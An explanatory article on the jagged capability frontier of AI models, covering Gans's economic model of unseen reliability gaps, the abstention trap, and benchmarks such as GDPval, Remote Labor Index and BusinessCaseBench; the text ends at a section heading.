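# The uneven and partly undiscovered abilities of frontier AI models, and why use lags behind them

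## What a capability frontier is, and where ability is lost before it becomes use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Most are large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which take in and produce text, images or computer code. They do some expert work very well but fail at other work that looks similar or easier, and nobody has a complete list of what they can and cannot do. A model's capability frontier is the boundary between the tasks it can do to a stated standard and the tasks it cannot. How much people get out of a model depends on where that boundary is, whether they can find it, and many factors unrelated to the model, such as who is liable for a mistake.

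As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from the independent evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

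### Why "what can it do?" has no single answer

To define "frontier model" more precisely, lawmakers used the amount of computation in training. Under the California statute, as described in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The statute text on CounselStack defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for generality, and adaptable to many tasks. New York adopted California's wording in March 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation. But the legal and everyday definitions already cover different models. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, stayed under the threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN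 (2026) interpreted this as bad news for any treaty that relies on policing computing power. The everyday definition is the useful one for questions about ability.

The statute is right to use the word "generality", because developers do not build these models task by task. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate program then adjusts the model's internal weights to make the actual next word more probable, and the process repeats across an enormous body of text (*Jagged Intelligence*, The Yale Review). In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants.

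*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) describes "scaling laws", which let researchers predict some coarse measures of a future model's ability quite precisely from the amount of data, the size of the model and the computation used in pretraining. But these predictions don't cover specific tasks, such as finding the indemnity clause in a lease, so a developer can have a good idea of how much better the next model will be overall and still have little idea which new tasks it will do well.

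A developer also cannot find out what a model can do by testing everything. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) considers two possible master lists. O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation does, has 232 work activities at one level of detail, and the European Union's ESCO has about 14,000 skills. A list that long is impractical to test and hard to interpret, and any shorter one requires an arbitrary choice of what to leave out. Developers therefore rely on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which test only a sample of abilities. They are fairly open about what this leaves unknown. OpenAI admits in *AI for self empowerment* (2026) that it does not know the full extent of how its models will fit into business or private life, and that it takes a community of users to find new uses.

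Summary figures do not close the gap. A popular one is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) puts the figure for reliable completion at about one minute in 2022 and over 30 minutes by January 2026. A horizon is an average over the tasks the testers chose, and it changes with the success rate they set. Lewis's *General capability* (2026) makes the more basic objection that no existing measure is an interval scale, on which each extra unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree represents the same increase in temperature. A person with a particular job to do needs to know the model's local reliability, which is how often it is right on that kind of task. A model that is right nine times in ten on average may be right every time on one kind of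 task and half the time on a similar kind.

### Where the terms come from

Long before language models, people noticed that the tasks that are hard for machines differ from those that are hard for people. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but very hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox, and many people used it to predict that whatever is hard for humans will be easy for AI, and vice versa.

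Arvind Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* disputes the rule. He points out that nobody has tested it, and that a test would need a fair sample of tasks, which AI researchers don't have because they focus on the interesting ones. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. A sample that leaves these out will show a negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines, even if there is none across tasks in general.

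The objection is a good one against the rule, but it is weaker against the milder claim in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) that a task's difficulty for humans is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for machines. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline the cats in a photograph as well as people do until the 2010s. Adding tic-tac-toe and the stock market to the sample might well raise the correlation, but nobody needs guidance about those. People need it for the tasks in between, where their sense of what is hard poorly predicts what is hard for machines.

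The current term, "jagged technological frontier", comes from a 2023 experiment with management consultants. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues introduced it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* to describe how AI handles some tasks easily while others that seem no harder are beyond it. The working paper came out in September 2023 and was published in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). The earlier wording described the model alone, but the published abstract describes people using it, whose performance improves with AI help on some tasks and worsens on others within the same workflow.

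In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted about "jagged intelligence", his phrase for models that solve complex mathematics problems but misjudge whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replied within minutes with a link to it, and that Karpathy conceded he might have come across the expression before.

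Neither phrase came with a way of measuring anything. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose one. Jaggedness, in their definition, is unevenness judged against the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, so a model with the same peaks and valleys as people counts as smooth. For each task *i*, take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*:

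z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

They cap z at some limit, such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman score cannot dominate the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the z values across tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 13.2 on a mathematics contest where the human average is 6.24 and the standard deviation is 3.5, which gives z = 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which gives z = −1.02. Its J is therefore 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had z values of 2.29 and 0.47 and a J of 0.91, so it was both better and less jagged. These two tasks serve only as an illustration, and a different pair could have reversed the trend. A low J also does not imply high ability, since a model equally bad at everything would have a J of zero.

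Researchers disagree about whether the unevenness will last. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, expects it to persist. Morris and colleagues tend to agree, though they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself to overcome its weaknesses.

The meaning of "capability overhang" has changed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used it in March 2023 for abilities that nobody had yet discovered. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog, Clark wrote that when GPT-4 was released, neither OpenAI nor its partners had any idea of the full extent of what it could do. In January 2026 OpenAI gave the term its now usual meaning, the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. Three days later Osborne (2026), writing for OpenAI in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, used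 it for the gap between people who take advantage of the tools and everyone else.

OpenAI's own measurement fits Osborne's usage best. The company found that a heavy ChatGPT user, at the 95th percentile, draws on seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user on the same subscription plan. OpenAI calls this an imperfect proxy because it compares users with each other and doesn't directly measure what the model could do for them. Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that the company treats heavier use as higher productivity, and that heavier use benefits OpenAI first of all.

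### Four steps from ability to use

The definition in terms of value is worth keeping, but it lumps together losses of quite different kinds. Between a model's ability and any benefit from it stand four conditions, each of which presupposes the one before:

1. The model can do the task under some setup.
2. It can do the task under the setup the user has.
3. The user knows that it can.
4. The task, done with the model, is part of ordinary work.

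In an invented example of how the losses add up, a contract-review team has 100 kinds of task, from spotting a missing signature to comparing indemnity terms across all the leases in a merger.

| Condition | Kinds of task | Lost at this step | Cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model can do it under some setup | 70 | | |
| Model can do it under the firm's setup | 50 | 20 | Elicitation |
| Staff know that it can | 30 | 20 | Ignorance |
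| Part of the team's work | 12 | 18 | Other obstacles |

Thirty kinds of task lie outside the frontier. The team uses AI for 12 of the 70 inside it, and the other 58 fall into three groups of 20, 20 and 18.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. If the team pastes contracts into a chat window, the model sees only that text. A scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow, might let it open the schedules and check every cross-reference, so that it could do 20 more kinds of task. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model shows in a given test and what it can do with better elicitation. Ordinary users encounter a crude form of this gap without noticing. Willison (2026) points out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model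 than the typed version, so anyone who judged the technology by talking to it was not seeing what the typed version could do. The size of the gap for professional work is uncertain. A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a forum post, guesses that reinforcement learning has kept the gap stable or shrunk it since GPT-4 on the kinds of task that developers train for, while messier work whose results are hard to check may remain under-elicited.

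Clark was referring to ability lost through ignorance. This loss recurs because each new model moves the boundary, and what staff learned about the old one becomes outdated. Mollick's remedy, quoted in Willison (2024), is to keep an "impossibility list" of tasks that a model almost manages and to retry them whenever a new model comes out.

The other obstacles, including cost, confidentiality, liability, clients who forbid AI use, and incompatible software, can delay even a technology that everyone knows works. Narayanan cites the 40 years electric power took to replace steam in factories, and Waymo, which began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. The deployment lag is the time between a model becoming able to do a task and people widely using it for that task.

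The table is a simplification. It counts kinds of task without weighing their worth, so the 12 in use might account for most of the team's hours. All four figures also depend on the standard. If the firm demands 99% accuracy where it used to accept 95%, the 70 falls even if nothing else changes. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify the setup, so the overhang here is 58 kinds of task if "can do" means under the best setup and 38 if it means under the firm's own. The table also shows only missed uses, but staff may hand the model some of the 50 kinds of task it cannot do under their setup and get worse work as a result.

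Most of the available evidence concerns the last row, and you can't tell from a low figure there which earlier step failed. A second team might also use the model for 12 kinds of task because the model can do only 15 under any setup. A third might know of 65, but its insurer might bar it from using 53 of them. An outside observer would see the same level of use in all three teams. There is the same uncertainty in OpenAI's report that 19% of active, paying users of ChatGPT's business version had never used its data analysis feature. Those users may have no data to analyse, they may not know that the feature exists, or their employer may not let them upload the files.

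Slow uptake can therefore mean that the model cannot do the task, that it can but nobody knows, or that people know but something else stands in the way. The first calls for waiting for a better model, the second for experimenting with the present one, and the third for changing contracts, rules and software. The elicitation loss is hard to recognize because it looks like inability. Staff who tried the model on a cross-referenced lease and got a bad answer will report that it cannot do the job, but they have only seen it fail in their chat window. Finding out whether the model itself is incapable requires a second trial under a better setup.

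## Theory: why users cannot see where a model is reliable

Suppose the contract-review team has found the best setup for its model. It still has to decide, task by task, whether to rely on the answer, and its only figure is an average, such as a benchmark score. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) works out what a sensible person would do in that position. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, treats AI adoption as an information problem. Economists have long studied buyers who cannot tell a good product from a bad one before they buy. The same AI product is good at some tasks and bad at others, so a buyer who has tried it on one task may have learned little about the next.

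### How gaps in knowledge produce uneven errors

Gans puts every task on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has a numerical correct answer, and the answers follow Brownian motion, a random path, along the line. The difference between the answers to two tasks is normally distributed, with variance equal to the distance between the tasks. Neighbouring tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, but the path is so rough that a small step can still change the answer noticeably.

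The AI model has the correct answer only at certain points, which fall on the line at random, with an average of λ (lambda) points per unit of length. For a task between two of these points, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line between the two known answers. A valuer does the same when pricing 15 Mill Street halfway between the sale prices of numbers 10 and 20. Under Gans's assumptions, no better estimate is possible.

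How far off the guess is likely to be depends on where the task lies. If it is a distance *a* from the known point on one side and *b* from the known point on the other, the expected squared error is

σ² = ab / (a + b)

The error is zero at a known point. In a gap of length 8, the error is 1 × 7 / 8, or 0.875, for a task one unit from the end and 4 × 4 / 8, or 2, for a task in the middle. In a gap of length 2, the error is at most 0.5. The average error across a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length.

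Users cannot see where the gaps are, because the model answers every task, and an answer from the middle of a long gap looks just like one from beside a known point.

### Why users meet the long gaps so often

To explain what follows for users, Gans compares the model's knowledge to a bridge. The known points are pylons, and the planks between them sag more the longer the span. Suppose that the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But of every 10 metres that someone walks, 2 are on a short span and 8 are on a long one, so the average span under the walker's feet is

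0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

If the walker can tolerate an average of up to 6 metres, the engineer's figure makes the bridge look safe when it is not. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why bus passengers wait, on average, longer than half the average interval between buses, because more of them arrive during the long intervals.

The size of the effect depends on how much the gaps vary. Take the standard deviation of the gap lengths, divide it by their mean, and call the result CV, the coefficient of variation. The gap in which a randomly placed task falls has an average length of

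mean gap × (1 + CV²)

The bridge's spans have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, so the CV is 0.6, and 5 × 1.36 is again 6.8.

When points fall at random with density λ, the mean gap is 1/λ. Gaps of length *x* occur with probability density λe^(−λx), so there are many short ones and a few very long ones. A task lands in a gap with a probability proportional to the gap's length. Multiplying the density by *x*, and dividing by the mean so that the probabilities still add up to one, gives λ²xe^(−λx), the distribution of gap lengths that users experience. Its mean is 2/λ, twice the ordinary mean. Since the average error in a gap is one-sixth of its length, the average error that users meet is

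(1/6) × (2/λ) = 1/(3λ)

Someone who reasoned from the mean gap would have expected half of that, 1/(6λ).

Real tasks differ in more than one way, so a line represents them poorly. With more dimensions, each known point has a region of tasks that are closer to it than to any other known point. Large regions still contain more tasks than small ones, so the paradox holds, but the error may not exactly double.

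### When it is sensible to stay away

Whether an average error of 1/(3λ) is acceptable depends on the job. Gans gives a value of 0 to doing the task without AI and a value of 1 to a perfect AI answer. The gain from using the model on a given task is then

1 − σ²/q

where *q* is the user's tolerance for error. When σ² equals *q*, the user gains nothing from the model. Tolerance is high when mistakes are cheap or easy to catch, as in suggesting names for a product, and low when they are expensive or hard to catch, as in calculating a drug dose.

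Gans's "blind" user knows the average error but cannot see the error on the task at hand, so must use the model for everything or for nothing. Putting the average error into the formula gives an expected gain of 1 − 1/R, where R = 3λq is the user's tolerance divided by the average error. The rule is therefore to adopt the model only if R is at least 1.

If the density is 1 and the tolerance is 0.25, then R = 0.75. The blind user expects to lose 0.33 per task (1 − 1/0.75 ≈ −0.33) and so does not use the model.

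Now suppose a user with the same model, tasks and tolerance can see the error in advance and declines every task where it is above 0.25. In a gap of length 1 (the average) or less, every task is safe. In a gap of length 4, only the tasks within about 0.27 of either end are safe. Gans's formulas imply that this user accepts about half of all tasks and gains about 0.26 per task, counting declined tasks as zero. The average gain on the accepted tasks is about 0.53. Using the model on the other half would have lost about 1.19 per task, so using it for everything produces an average loss.

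A user who cannot tell which tasks the model does reliably is right not to use it, but misses out on the half of the tasks it could do at a profit. A reliable way to identify those tasks would be worth up to 0.26 per task to the user. Developers could provide part of this, for example through confidence scores that match how often the model is right, or by having the model decline to answer when it has no support for an answer.

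### What greater scale changes

Gans represents a bigger or better-trained model by a higher density of known points, λ. Doubling λ halves the average error. On the bridge, twice as many pylons would turn the spans of 2 and 8 metres into spans of 1 and 4. Every part of the bridge would be safer, but the spans would be as uneven as before relative to their average. The walker would still spend 80% of the time on the longer spans, and the walker's average would fall from 6.8 metres to 3.4, which is still 1.36 times the engineer's. With randomly scattered points, CV is 1 at every density, so the average gap users meet is always twice the mean gap.

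The table shows how much the two users lose from the remaining unevenness, calculated with Gans's formulas, as the density doubles twice and their tolerance stays the same.

| R | Blind user's expected gain per task | Selective user's gain per task | Share of tasks the selective user accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.33, so stays away | 0.26 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 96% |

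At R = 1.5 the blind user adopts the model for every task, including the 22% on which it does more harm than good. By R = 3 the user would gain almost nothing from seeing local reliability. Jaggedness therefore survives scaling in Gans's theory, but this is easy to overstate, because for a fixed job the unevenness eventually stops mattering much. It keeps mattering if people respond to better models by giving them work where mistakes do more harm, which lowers *q* and can leave R unchanged.

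The blind user also responds abruptly to progress. If R rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the model's average error has halved, but the blind user still does not adopt it. A further rise to 1 brings full adoption. The selective user benefits from every improvement. Two firms with the same model could therefore show very different trends in use just because only one can tell good answers from bad. Its use could grow gradually, while the other's could stay flat for years and then rise steeply.

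Where a developer adds knowledge also matters. Adding a pylon in the middle of the 8-metre span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres, with an experienced average of 3.6 metres. If the pylon goes in the middle of the 2-metre span, the spans are 1, 1 and 8 metres and the experienced average is 6.6 metres. The engineer's average is 3.3 metres in both cases, so a developer who works to that figure has no reason to prefer splitting the long span, although the walker gains far more from it.

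Extra computation at the moment of use helps somewhat. Gans considers a slower "reasoning" mode that gives the model one more noisy clue about the answer. If the clue has an error of 1, combining it with the model's existing information reduces an error of 4 to 0.8, but an error of 0.25 only to 0.2. Most of the benefit therefore comes in the long gaps, where the slow mode keeps the error below 1. But the slow mode takes extra time and money on every task, and a user who cannot see the gaps does not know when it is worth using.

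### Learning the map, and the abstention trap

Few people have a gauge that shows them the error in advance. They have to build up a map of where the model is reliable by using it and checking the results. Gans describes an ideal learner. This person checks one answer at a time, gets a noisy reading of the model's error on that kind of task, and assumes that similar tasks have similar errors. The next check always goes to the kind of task about which the learner is least certain. After *t* checks, the learner's uncertainty about the least understood kind of task is at most

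4σₙ²γₜ / (t − t₀)

Here σₙ² is the noise in a single check, and t₀ is the number of checks needed to reduce the worst uncertainty to that level. The important quantity is γₜ, the most that any *t* checks could reveal about the map. When tasks vary in only a few ways, γₜ grows slowly and the bound drops quickly. If they vary in many ways, each check reveals something new but little about the rest, so γₜ grows almost as fast as *t* and the bound hardly drops.

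For one standard type of rough map, halving the bound takes about four times as many checks if tasks vary along one dimension, such as length, and about 2,000 times as many if they vary along ten, including length, language, jurisdiction and file format (ignoring logarithmic factors). A team that processes one standard lease all day could learn its map in weeks, while a general counsel's office might never finish learning its own.

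Gans calls this result "a speed limit on mastery", which is a little misleading. The formula is an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains, so it guarantees that the ideal learner does at least this well. It doesn't rule out faster learning, for example by someone with a better sense of which tasks resemble each other. The conclusion that open-ended work takes longer to learn than narrow work is plausible, but it is inferred from the guarantee being weaker for open-ended work.

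Most people also cannot test as the ideal learner does, because the kinds of task they are least sure of are often the ones where a failure would do harm. Gans therefore adds a cautious user, who hands over a task only if a pessimistic estimate of the error is within tolerance, and who learns only from the tasks handed over. This caution is reasonable in the short run, but over time it leads to what Gans calls the abstention trap.

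Suppose that in March the contract-review team finds its model bad at comparing indemnity terms across leases and stops using it for that. In June a new version arrives that does the comparison well. The team keeps using the model to spot missing signatures but never tries it on indemnity terms again, so it doesn't find out that the model has improved. Gans proves a strict version of this. If two possible updates are identical near the tasks a user has tried, but one is much better further away, the user will behave the same way under both until something leads them to try a task outside the familiar area. If nothing ever does, they gain nothing from the extra improvement.

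Users do notice improvements on tasks they already delegate, or on tasks close to those. If the new version also becomes better at spotting missing initials, a task the team already gives it, the good results make the team less pessimistic about similar tasks, such as finding missing dates. The team's use of the model then spreads to those tasks. So a developer who wants customers to notice progress does better to improve the model on tasks just beyond what they already delegate than on tasks they gave up on long ago. Other improvements go unnoticed unless somebody deliberately retests the model, which is the purpose of Mollick's "impossibility list".

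The trap is a more precise version of the explanation that the model can do the task but nobody knows. It also explains why users do not simply discover the ability by using the model, since they keep to tasks where they already feel safe.

### When the benchmark and the workplace have different tasks

So far we have assumed that the user knows the system's correct average reliability. In practice, a firm usually has only an average measured on someone else's tasks, such as a benchmark score. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that a system does worse in a firm than on a benchmark exactly when the firm uses it most for the tasks it handles worst.

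An invented example has two categories of work, drafting letters and reconciling accounts. The model fails on 5% of the letters and 25% of the reconciliations. A benchmark with equal numbers of each reports a failure rate of 15%. For a firm where reconciliation makes up 80% of the work, the rate is

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 25% = 21%

A firm with the opposite mix would see 9%. Each result follows from the firm's mix, so both firms could have predicted theirs if the benchmark had published its scores by category.

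The mix of tasks can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival model fails on 18% of both kinds of task. It has a higher failure rate on the benchmark, 18% against 15%, but the reconciliation firm would be better off with it. The mix also changes how much a repair helps. Halving the failure rate on reconciliations would lower the benchmark failure rate by 6.25 percentage points and the firm's by 10. Removing every failure on letters would lower the benchmark rate by 2.5 points and the firm's by only 1. Gans therefore wants providers to report performance by category, so that each organisation can apply its own weights.

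The bridge example shows a more severe version of the same problem. When known points are randomly scattered, a benchmark that gives every gap equal weight, as the engineer did, shows half the average error that users encounter. At R = 0.75, a manager reading that benchmark would calculate a ratio of 1.5 and expect a gain of 0.33 per task. Employees told to use the model for everything would lose 0.33 per task, even though the manager's estimate would be correct for the tasks in the benchmark.

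It is uncertain whether real benchmarks resemble the engineer's survey. Gans argues that many do, because they average over a fixed list of subjects without regard to how often each comes up. He treats Chatbot Arena, where members of the public submit their own questions and vote on the answers, as closer to real use. There is better evidence that the mix of tasks in benchmarks is wrong for most workplaces. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, for AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions in software. A language model matched a sample of these tasks to occupations in O\*NET, and human annotators agreed with its choices about 90% of the time.

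Most of the benchmark tasks fell under computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the matched examples and legal work for 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks are digital. They attribute the imbalance largely to benchmark designers' preference for tasks that are easy to state and check.

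A law firm therefore cannot infer its own failure rate from a typical agent benchmark. Its true rate may not be higher than the benchmark's. That depends on whether models are worse at legal work than at programming, and counting tasks is not enough to determine this.

Reweighting is also limited to the categories that a benchmark contains, and some aspects of work are missing from most benchmarks. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, looked for the difficulties that arise because work takes place inside an organisation and depends on relations among its parts. They found that fewer than a quarter of prominent benchmarks claim to cover any of these. Even if reweighting gives the accounts department a perfectly weighted average of 21%, the department still doesn't know which of its reconciliations are wrong, so it remains blind in Gans's sense.

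Averages can also mislead when a single large error is ruinous. Gans extends the theory to losses that grow faster than the error does. A hospital and an advertising agency could then both be right to choose different models, because low-stakes users prefer the model with the best average, while high-stakes users may prefer one with a slightly worse average and fewer extreme failures.

### How much depends on the assumptions

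Gans proposes a set of mechanisms, each of which depends on particular assumptions, but does not estimate the theory from data. Gans does not measure the density of known points, the tolerance for any profession, or how quickly real users learn, so readers cannot tell whether tax accountants, for example, are at R = 0.75 or R = 3. The doubling of experienced error also follows from the theory's set-up and is not an observed fact about ChatGPT.

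The least realistic of these assumptions is that known points fall at random. Developers choose their training data and reward some abilities much more than others. In a small experiment reported in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained neural networks on a puzzle where each board has five totals and only one matters for the prediction. He then used a simple classifier to try to read each total from the network's internal state. It recovered the total that mattered 97–98% of the time and the others 5–10% of the time. The networks had picked up what the task required and much less about the other totals, which illustrates how selective training can be. The networks were tiny and the puzzle was artificial, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way.

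If coverage in large models also follows what training rewards, a user who understands what causes the gaps can guess where some of them are. A lawyer might reason that developers can check automatically whether code runs but not whether an indemnity clause is wise, and so trust the model less with the clause. Assuming that users cannot see the gaps at all would then be too pessimistic. But some areas could also stay sparsely covered through many rounds of scaling, as Gans acknowledges when he suggests letting the density of points vary from place to place. His result that relative unevenness never changes would no longer hold, because it assumes that scale adds points at random everywhere. Developers who deliberately filled the longest gaps would make their models more even.

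Gans also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, and his result depends on this more than it first appears to. Suppose walkers spend 80% of their time on the 2-metre spans, perhaps because the builders put the most pylons where the most people walk. Their experienced average is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8, or 3.2 metres, which is better than the engineer's 5. Developers have commercial reasons to build this way. The inspection paradox can therefore make users' experienced average either worse or better than the engineer's, so it is safer to apply the benchmark paper's rule, which compares what a firm uses with what the system does badly.

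The abstention trap depends on users drawing conclusions only about closely similar tasks. Real people may generalise much more widely. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people worked with an AI that made diagrams. Those who saw more errors used it less, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. This is consistent with people judging a tool by its overall error rate rather than by how it does on each kind of task, though the experiment did not test this directly. Broad generalisation could weaken the trap or make it worse. One impressive answer might prompt the contract-review team to retry everything it had given up on, but one silly mistake might lead it to stop using the model altogether.

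The trap also depends on users learning only from the work they delegate. People also learn from colleagues, the news and their own experiments. For example, someone can ask a model to compare two old leases whose differences they already know, at no risk to any client. The strict result, in which an improvement goes unnoticed forever, is therefore an extreme case. It is most realistic where experiments are expensive, policy forbids them, or nobody has time for them.

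Finally, Gans deliberately assumes that an update never makes the model worse at any task, to rule out a good reason for caution. Under this assumption, users who are slow to adopt a new version can only miss out. But if an update made the model better at ten kinds of task and broke two, its average performance would rise while a firm that depends on those two would be worse off. The firm's old map of where the model is reliable would now be wrong, and it would have to retest the tasks it trusts as well as the tasks it avoids. Delaying the update could then be prudent, and an observer could no longer take the delay as a sign that the firm did not know what the new version could do.

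Staff would also notice breakages more easily than improvements. They do the two broken tasks every day, so they would discover the damage within days. Many of the ten improvements might be in tasks that the firm gave up on long ago and nobody checks. Users in that position would come to think updates are worse than they are, and each release would give them another reason to stay with the few uses they already trust.

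## Benchmarks: how uneven performance is across tasks and occupations

Gans's theory explains why a model's errors should be uneven, but only tests of real models can show how uneven they are.

### What the jaggedness index can measure

Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index, J, which is the spread of a model's scores in human standard deviations. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the scores. In their example of a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles, J fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro.

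Much of that fall may come from the tests' maximum scores. Full marks are only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average in the mathematics contest and 1.57 above it on the puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore had room to gain about 0.5 standard deviations in mathematics and about 2.6 on the puzzles. Any model that approaches full marks on both will have a J near 0.47, even if its abilities remain very uneven on harder problems.

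J also depends on which people the model is compared with. Only students who did well in an earlier round can enter the contest, so its average score is that of strong young mathematicians. Compared with adults in general, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, which would raise its J to 2.01. Adding a third task could also reverse the trend. If Gemini 3 Pro were two standard deviations below people at reading floor plans, its J would rise from 0.91 to 1.76.

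A convincing index would need many tasks, and each way of choosing them has a drawback. A list of mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, has only 10 to 20 entries, but Morris and colleagues warn that nobody has established that high scores on them carry over to practical work. A list of job skills is easier for users to interpret but far longer. A list of what people already do with AI would match present use but leave out uses nobody has found yet.

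### Three tests built from real work

Some researchers compare the model's work directly with a professional's instead of converting scores to a human scale. The broadest of these tests is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, the researchers chose the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, which take an expert seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list and look up the international standards it must meet.

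Other professionals from the same occupation compare the model's work with the human expert's, without labels to show which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie. Each comparison takes them over an hour on average. In the first results, from 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*

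Models with similar average scores failed in different ways. GPT-5 was the most accurate and lost mainly because of bad formatting, while Claude produced the best-looking documents but more often missed part of the instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to deliver promised files. Employers could reasonably have chosen different models depending on whether they cared more about correct sums or presentable slides.

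Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, trust GDPval's upward trend more than its level, partly because OpenAI was testing its own products and partly because the graders often disagreed. The first concern seems minor, since a competitor's model scored highest. The second is more serious, because two human graders agreed only 71% of the time, so a good deal of any single result depends on who judged it. Scores for single occupations are even less reliable, because the 220 tasks behind the published results include only five per occupation. If a model's true success rate in an occupation is 50%, chance alone will typically move its score by about 22 percentage points.

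*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests complete jobs. Its 240 projects were bought from freelancers on Upwork, with some added from other sources, and include product animations, architectural drawings, music arrangements and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few long ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

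Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but almost every project failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. At a pass rate of 2.5%, two evaluators who each passed projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

That 2.5% was the best result when the index came out in October 2025. An update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the update to July 2026 and puts Fable 5 at 16.1%. The newer models also had better tools and more time, so not all of the increase is due to the models.

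BusinessCaseBench, from July 2026, has 615 open-ended questions drawn from 238 case studies that business schools use to train managers, across 18 disciplines (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*). One question is whether a hospital should promote an excellent clinician who works badly with others. A language model grades each answer against a checklist based on the instructor's solution to the case. To validate this procedure, three trained people wrote their own checklists for some of the questions and graded the answers without seeing the automated versions.

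Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 88.4% of the checklist on average, GPT-5.4 satisfied 87.2% and Gemini 3 Flash 81.6%. But Sonnet 4.6 satisfied every item on only 49.6% of the questions, and Fable 5, which Patel and colleagues tested later, did so on 50.9%.

| Test | What the model produces | Who judges it | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A document, spreadsheet or similar piece of work | Professionals in the same occupation | 74% at least as good as an expert's (February 2026) |
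| Remote Labor Index | A complete freelance project | Trained human evaluators | 15.8% acceptable to a client (July 2026) |
| BusinessCaseBench, partial credit | An answer to a case question | A language model with a checklist | 88.4% of items satisfied |
| BusinessCaseBench, complete answers | The same | The same | 50.9% of answers complete |

### Why the scores are so far apart

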